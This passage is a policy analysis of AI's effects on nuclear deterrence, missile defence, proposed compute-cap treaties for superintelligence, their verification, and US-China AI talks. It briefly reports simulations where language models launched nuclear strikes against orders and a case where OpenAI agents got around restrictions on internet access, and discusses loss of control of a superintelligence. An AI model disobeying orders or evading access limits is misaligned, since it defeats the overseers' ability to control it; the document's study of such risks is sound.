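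AI probably explains only a small part of this expansion. China had begun it by about 2020, when its planners already faced the older threats. It also had the money and wanted the standing of a great power. Better surveillance through AI may have added to the pressure, but China has published too little about its nuclear planning for outsiders to say how much.

### Missile defence after the treaty

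In January 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a missile shield, later named Golden Dome, that would protect the United States against Russia and China as well as smaller countries. Since withdrawing from the ABM Treaty, the United States had aimed to defend itself only against small attacks. In May 2025 Trump said the shield would cost $175 billion and be ready by the end of his term. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, for a system that could stop only one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea.

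The cost is high mainly because an interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and is out of range of any given launch site for most of that time. Todd Harrison, a defence analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, calculated in 2025 that about 950 interceptors would be needed to keep one within reach of a single missile as it climbed. Ten missiles launched together would require about 9,500. AI could help the interceptors choose targets but could not keep them above Russia or China.

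China and Russia jointly called the plan deeply destabilising in May 2025. They can add missiles or decoys for much less than the United States would spend on intercepting them, so they have little reason to fear that they will soon lose the ability to retaliate. But like the planners who worry about AI, they have to consider how the system might develop over the next twenty years. Russia had already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, which would pass beneath any missile shield. A proposal to cap missiles while leaving defences unlimited would be hard for either country to accept.

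On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. They agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

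### Human control over nuclear use

The United States and China have agreed on one principle about AI and nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their political statement created no treaty obligation. They did not define human control or provide any way to check it.

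Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, finds growing international agreement on the principle and calls it "necessary" but "insufficient". He wants the nuclear powers to make a formal commitment and to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations. At Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, which is much vaguer than the statement in Lima.

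Two rivals could make the pledge partly because it requires them to give up very little at present, even less than the ban on blinding lasers required of its parties. No president gains much by letting a computer decide to start a nuclear war, and a country with submarines that would survive an attack can take its time before retaliating.

The pledge does not restrict AI that tracks missiles, warns of an attack or recommends a response. The Pentagon plans to connect nuclear command with a wider network in which AI sorts incoming information, according to Fujimoto and Benz. A president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning and no time to question how the software produced it. A person would still make the decision, but might do little more than approve the software's recommendation.

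Fujimoto and Benz also describe experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. In a 2024 study, all five models escalated conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. These were games with invented countries, so they are weak evidence of how a military system would behave, but they are a reason for leaders to be careful about asking such models for advice.

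Human control could become a greater military disadvantage if AI did make nuclear forces easier to find. A government that expected to lose most of its missiles in the first half hour of an attack would want to fire them sooner, and might consider automating part of the response. The Soviet Union partly automated its own response in the 1980s because it feared that an American attack would kill its leaders before they could give an order. Its Perimeter system could detect nuclear explosions and help pass on the command to retaliate. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker would still have made the final decision.

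## Proposed agreements to limit advanced AI

The United States and China agree that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but no treaty limits the capabilities of the AI systems a country may build. Several researchers have proposed such a treaty because they worry about superintelligence, AI that would be much better than people at every kind of mental work. Some fear that nobody could control it, and others that the first country to have it could dominate the rest. Better software lets developers do more each year with the same computers, so a fixed limit on computing power would become less effective even if everyone obeyed it. A country that cheated successfully might also become too powerful to punish.

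### What the proposals would restrict

Developers train a large AI model by having computers adjust billions of numbers inside it until it performs well on huge amounts of data. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest training runs use thousands of specialised chips, which outsiders can count because the chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a small number of factories.

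The least demanding proposal would only require countries to reveal what they are training. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and accept monitoring of it. The agreement would not limit the size of declared runs. AI companies, cloud providers and other owners of large computing clusters would keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A secretariat run by both countries would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if they did not match. Daley, the chief AI officer of a Canadian university, calls this a weaker bargain than a cap because it warns each side of what the other is building without stopping it.

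A cap would forbid training runs above a certain size. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out what such a ban could look like. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing AI systems.

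To enforce the cap, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone who wanted to break the cap in a few months would need far more chips, which inspectors would be looking for.

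The MIRI draft would also halt research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify such a halt and notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas. Even so, the research halt is probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because a new training method may take only a few pages to write down.

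### How better algorithms erode a cap

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of k each year. After t years, a training run at a fixed compute cap C can achieve what would have required C × kᵗ when the cap began. After three years, that is equivalent to 27C if k is 3, or 216C if k is 6. Developers can make these gains without violating the cap, just as the United States and the Soviet Union could multiply their warheads without breaking the SALT I limit on launchers.

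Estimates of k vary widely. A 2024 paper led by Anson Ho found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which makes k about 2.7. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% interval for that halving time as 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a k between 1.8 and 6.3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates k at about 3 from the falling price of running openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

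*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of 38 tests on one scale and estimates k at about 6. The estimate depends on how much extra compute improves a model when nothing else changes, and there was enough data to work this out for only three families of models. Depending on the family, k could be anywhere from 1 to 50. In February 2026 Ho wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that his best guess was 10, with an 80% chance that k lay between 2 and 50, though he added that his answer might change from day to day.

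Other methods give more extreme results. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a k of only 1.6 when training data and model size stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute.

| Estimate | k | What a cap of C allows after three years | Years until a capped run matches one 100 times larger today |
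|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 4C | 9.8 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 27C | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 216C | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1,000C | 2.0 |
| MIRI | 60 | 216,000C | 1.1 |

These estimates come from years in which developers were using more and more compute, so k might be lower under a treaty. Developers can train a small model with little compute on the answers of a larger one, but if nobody may build larger models, this method stops helping once the small models have caught up with the best existing ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also finds that most of the gains since 2012 came from two changes that help more at larger scales. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, compared with more than 3,000 for the large models of 2023. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, though, so the figure for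 large models is an extrapolation.

A cap could also increase k, because developers who could not buy more compute would work harder to use it efficiently. Efficiency also improves unevenly. According to the 2024 paper, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 all at once. Negotiators could agree to lower a cap by a fixed proportion every year, but they could not plan for a jump like that.

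Scher and colleagues want to halt research for these reasons. They assume that k is 3, so the number of chips that someone may own without monitoring would have to shrink to a third each year. After three years of such progress, 16 H100s could match the result of today's 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 54 days, instead of the four years they need now. To keep the time at four years, the limit would have to fall below a single chip. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong even if it were.

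### Capability gained after training

A cap on training also doesn't limit the compute that a finished model uses when it runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers can improve a model's answers by using more compute at this stage. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. A user can also run the same model many times and keep the best result. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one correct solution. The user must then be able to recognise it, so this works well for computer code, which the user can test, and less well for a military plan.

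Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would check whether chips are training new models or running old ones. An intelligence agency that ran thousands of copies of a permitted model on one problem for a month would pass that check. This takes a lot of chips, but to an inspector it may look like ordinary use. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed limiting the rate at which models run as well as their training. Such a limit would be much more intrusive because it would affect hospitals, companies and everyone else who uses AI.

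Scher and colleagues prefer to set the training cap low enough that no dangerous model exists to run, which makes timing important. In November 2025, they thought their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but warned that better use of compute at run time could change this. Developers have since spent another year training models.

### When late detection does not deter

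In the simple game of compliance, a cheater who gets caught ends up with P, the payoff from an unrestrained arms race. This may be wrong for a country that has already finished building a superintelligence. If Q is what the cheater receives in each period after discovery, the condition becomes

**T − R ≤ p × δ(R − Q)/(1 − δ)**

When Q equals P, the condition is unchanged. But if a lead brings lasting dominance, Q is at least as large as R, so the right-hand side is zero or negative. Since T is larger than R, the condition then fails even if the others are certain to discover the cheating later. Caring about the future normally makes a government more likely to comply, but if Q is larger than R, it makes cheating more attractive, because the cheater expects to enjoy its dominance for a long time.

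The others can then deter cheating only by stopping the training run before it finishes. Suppose they manage this with probability s. A cheater they stop receives P from then on, and one they do not stop receives Q. If an unfinished model brings no extra benefit, a government will comply as long as sP + (1 − s)Q is no larger than R, which gives

**s ≥ (Q − R)/(Q − P)**

With the usual starting values of R = 3 and P = 1, the necessary chance of stopping the run rises quickly.

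| Value of a successful breach per period (Q) | Chance of stopping the run needed for compliance (s) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 11 | 80% |
| 101 | 98% |

Earlier agreements could work even when violations were detected slowly. The United States lost little during the long dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which never went into service. A large AI training run takes months, but once it ends, the owner can copy the model in hours. Daley says that a system that discovers a run only after it ends "provides information, not a warning". He wants chips to report on their use throughout training, with quick procedures for challenging a suspicious run.

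### Would the winner regret it?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would endanger even the country that won. It assumes, as supporters of racing do, that the first owner of a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might therefore attack the data centres used to build the system while it still could. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the winner if the winner lost control of it, and the very fast progress needed to gain such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control the system. The few people in charge of it could also overthrow their own government, so an American victory might end the democracy that supporters of racing wanted to protect.

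In one numerical example, each country receives 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone receives 2 and leaves the other with 0. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability c, then holding back is worth 10c on average, and racing is worth 2c + (1 − c). Holding back is better once c exceeds 1/9, or about 11%, so even poor verification might give governments enough confidence to hold back.

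This result depends heavily on the lone racer gaining little. If winning alone were worth 9.5, c would have to exceed two-thirds. If it were worth more than 10, holding back would not be the better choice at any level of trust.

The same point applies to Q in the extended condition. Suppose dominance is worth 11 per period if all goes well and −29 if it leads to war or loss of control. A 20% chance of disaster reduces Q, the average payoff, to 0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × 29 = 3, which is no better than restraint. If the chance is 10%, Q is 7, and the others would still need a two-in-three chance of stopping an illegal run.

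Katzke and Futerman have a strong reply to anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful, but compliance depends on how dangerous leaders believe it is. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A government may also trust its own scientists to avoid an accident, much as the German navy trusted its own tonnage figures in 1917. People who would gain power at home might not see that gain as a danger.

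A state may also risk losing control of its own project because it fears that a rival will build a superintelligence. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance that its own project would escape control, but a 20% chance that China will build a superintelligence if it does not. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead with its project. Katzke and Futerman want verification to lower the 20% estimate.

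The assumption of lasting dominance is also open to doubt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so leads are currently short. James Fearon's doubts about a disarming nuclear strike also apply, because a leader with a very capable AI still couldn't rehearse the attack. If rivals could catch up or keep a working deterrent, Q would fall back below R and later punishment would again have some effect. Katzke and Futerman agree that gradual progress would let other countries keep pace, but nobody can know how fast progress would be near superintelligence until somebody gets there.

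### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to prevent a race. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Schmidt is a former head of Google. They argue that any country trying to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and they call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". A rival could begin by spying on the project and secretly spoiling its training runs, then attack its computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centres.

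Sabotage would raise s without any treaty or trust, which makes it attractive to governments that cannot reach an agreement. But the attacker has to know about the training run and judge how close it is to success. A government that fears being too late may attack a project that was no threat, and the victim may retaliate. Nuclear deterrence carries less of this risk because a country can wait until the other side has attacked before it responds. Sabotage may also delay the project only briefly if the developer has stored copies of the half-trained model elsewhere.

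The threat of sabotage could make a treaty harder to reach. Under the MIRI draft, countries would gather their chips in known facilities that foreign inspectors visit, which would give rivals a list of targets. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. A country that expected an attack would prefer to spread out its data centres or put them underground, making them harder for inspectors to watch.

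Scher and colleagues' treaty would also permit sabotage, but only if diplomacy and sanctions had failed to stop a country from working towards superintelligence. Sabotage might be less dangerous under the treaty than without one, because the treaty would define the forbidden training runs in advance instead of leaving each government to decide for itself what counted as a bid for dominance.

Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has since also written about the danger to the winner. VOA reports that he wrote in an essay of 22 November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are.

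### Why more monitoring may not bring agreement

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification. They argue that a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and that it would be separate from the rest of the economy until it succeeded. Vaynman and Volpe's scheme would place such a project among the technologies that are easiest to control. Katzke and Futerman concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less compute.

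Daley is less sure that such a project would be separate. The same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check the size of a training run, an inspector might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and what they are calculating. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computers in a crisis and how its best laboratory works.

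He expects this to set off a loop. A government that fears espionage will restrict what inspectors can see, which leaves doubts about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can use these doubts to demand more proof, which requires more access and increases the original fear of espionage. AI makes the loop worse because it can extract more from the same data. Someone might work out a laboratory's schedule by combining even a bare series of reports on chip use with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity figures. The inspected country also has to consider what future AI systems could learn from data its rival has stored.

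Daley's main historical example is the attempt to ban nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and no scientific calculation could show how many inspections were enough. Opponents of a ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, though people disagreed about how practical this was. The treaty that year did not cover underground tests.

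Arguments about compute limits could follow the same pattern. Someone can always describe a training run slightly too small, too spread out or too efficient for inspectors to detect, and say that this makes the whole agreement useless. Some of these objections will be correct, which makes it harder to recognise the ones that people raise only to block an agreement.

Daley suggests designing the monitoring so that it reveals only whether a country has complied, and letting the inspected country check what information leaves its territory. Cryptography might allow inspectors to verify how much a chip had calculated without learning what it calculated. He also wants experts from both sides to test such methods before governments commit themselves to fixed positions. Scientists from many countries did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades. Daley admits that these measures would only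 slow the loop, and that nobody has shown they would work against a determined government.

The INF Treaty suggests that the loop can stop, since its negotiators eventually settled for narrower inspections. But intermediate-range missiles had no civilian use, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union expected one undetected missile to decide the contest. In Daley's example, both governments also have to want warning more than secrecy. He acknowledges that a country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to take part.

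### Companies that promised to pause

AI companies have already found it difficult to hold back while competitors continue. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models, but it dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The original pledge bound only Anthropic, so it offered no assurance that anyone else would stop, and Anthropic could drop it as easily as other companies had dropped their limits on military use.

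On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the essay and promised to do the same, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that the industry did not need to slow down.

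This is similar to Daley's proposal because the evaluators would make dangerous work easier to notice without limiting how much compute a company could use. A company could also take this step without falling behind, whereas coordinating the pace of progress would have required competitors to agree.

OpenAI temporarily went further, for a different reason. In late September it paused training of its latest models after its AI agents got around restrictions on their internet access. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. This gives some support to Katzke and Futerman, because the danger was to OpenAI itself and it stopped without waiting for its competitors. But a pause while engineers fix a particular problem is much easier to accept than a permanent limit on what a company may build.

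### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China now hold regular talks on AI but have not publicly discussed a cap. Their officials met before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed at the summit to create a channel for AI safety. They also agreed to start what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

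Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the American aims in a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also said they would continue to compete. Such alerts would help prevent misunderstandings, but they would come after something had gone wrong, whereas Daley's agreement would give notice before training began.

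Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent said that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described is broader than the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons, but VOA found no mention of it in the written statements from the meeting. Neither government has explained how it would work or be verified, according to TechRadar (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

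Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes a summit at which both sides promised more cooperation on AI while preparing for further disputes over chips. The MIRI draft would also use export controls, but mainly against countries that refused to join. The United States currently uses them against China, the country whose participation the agreement would need most.

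The controls could also make a later treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues' verification plan relies on the fact that few companies make advanced chips. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy, because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors would have to track a second supply chain in a country that has reason to hide its capacity.

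American politics is another obstacle. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. Some members of Congress disagree, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who wants to ban superintelligence. Military contacts between the United States and China have grown, with talks in November on crisis communications and avoiding dangerous encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
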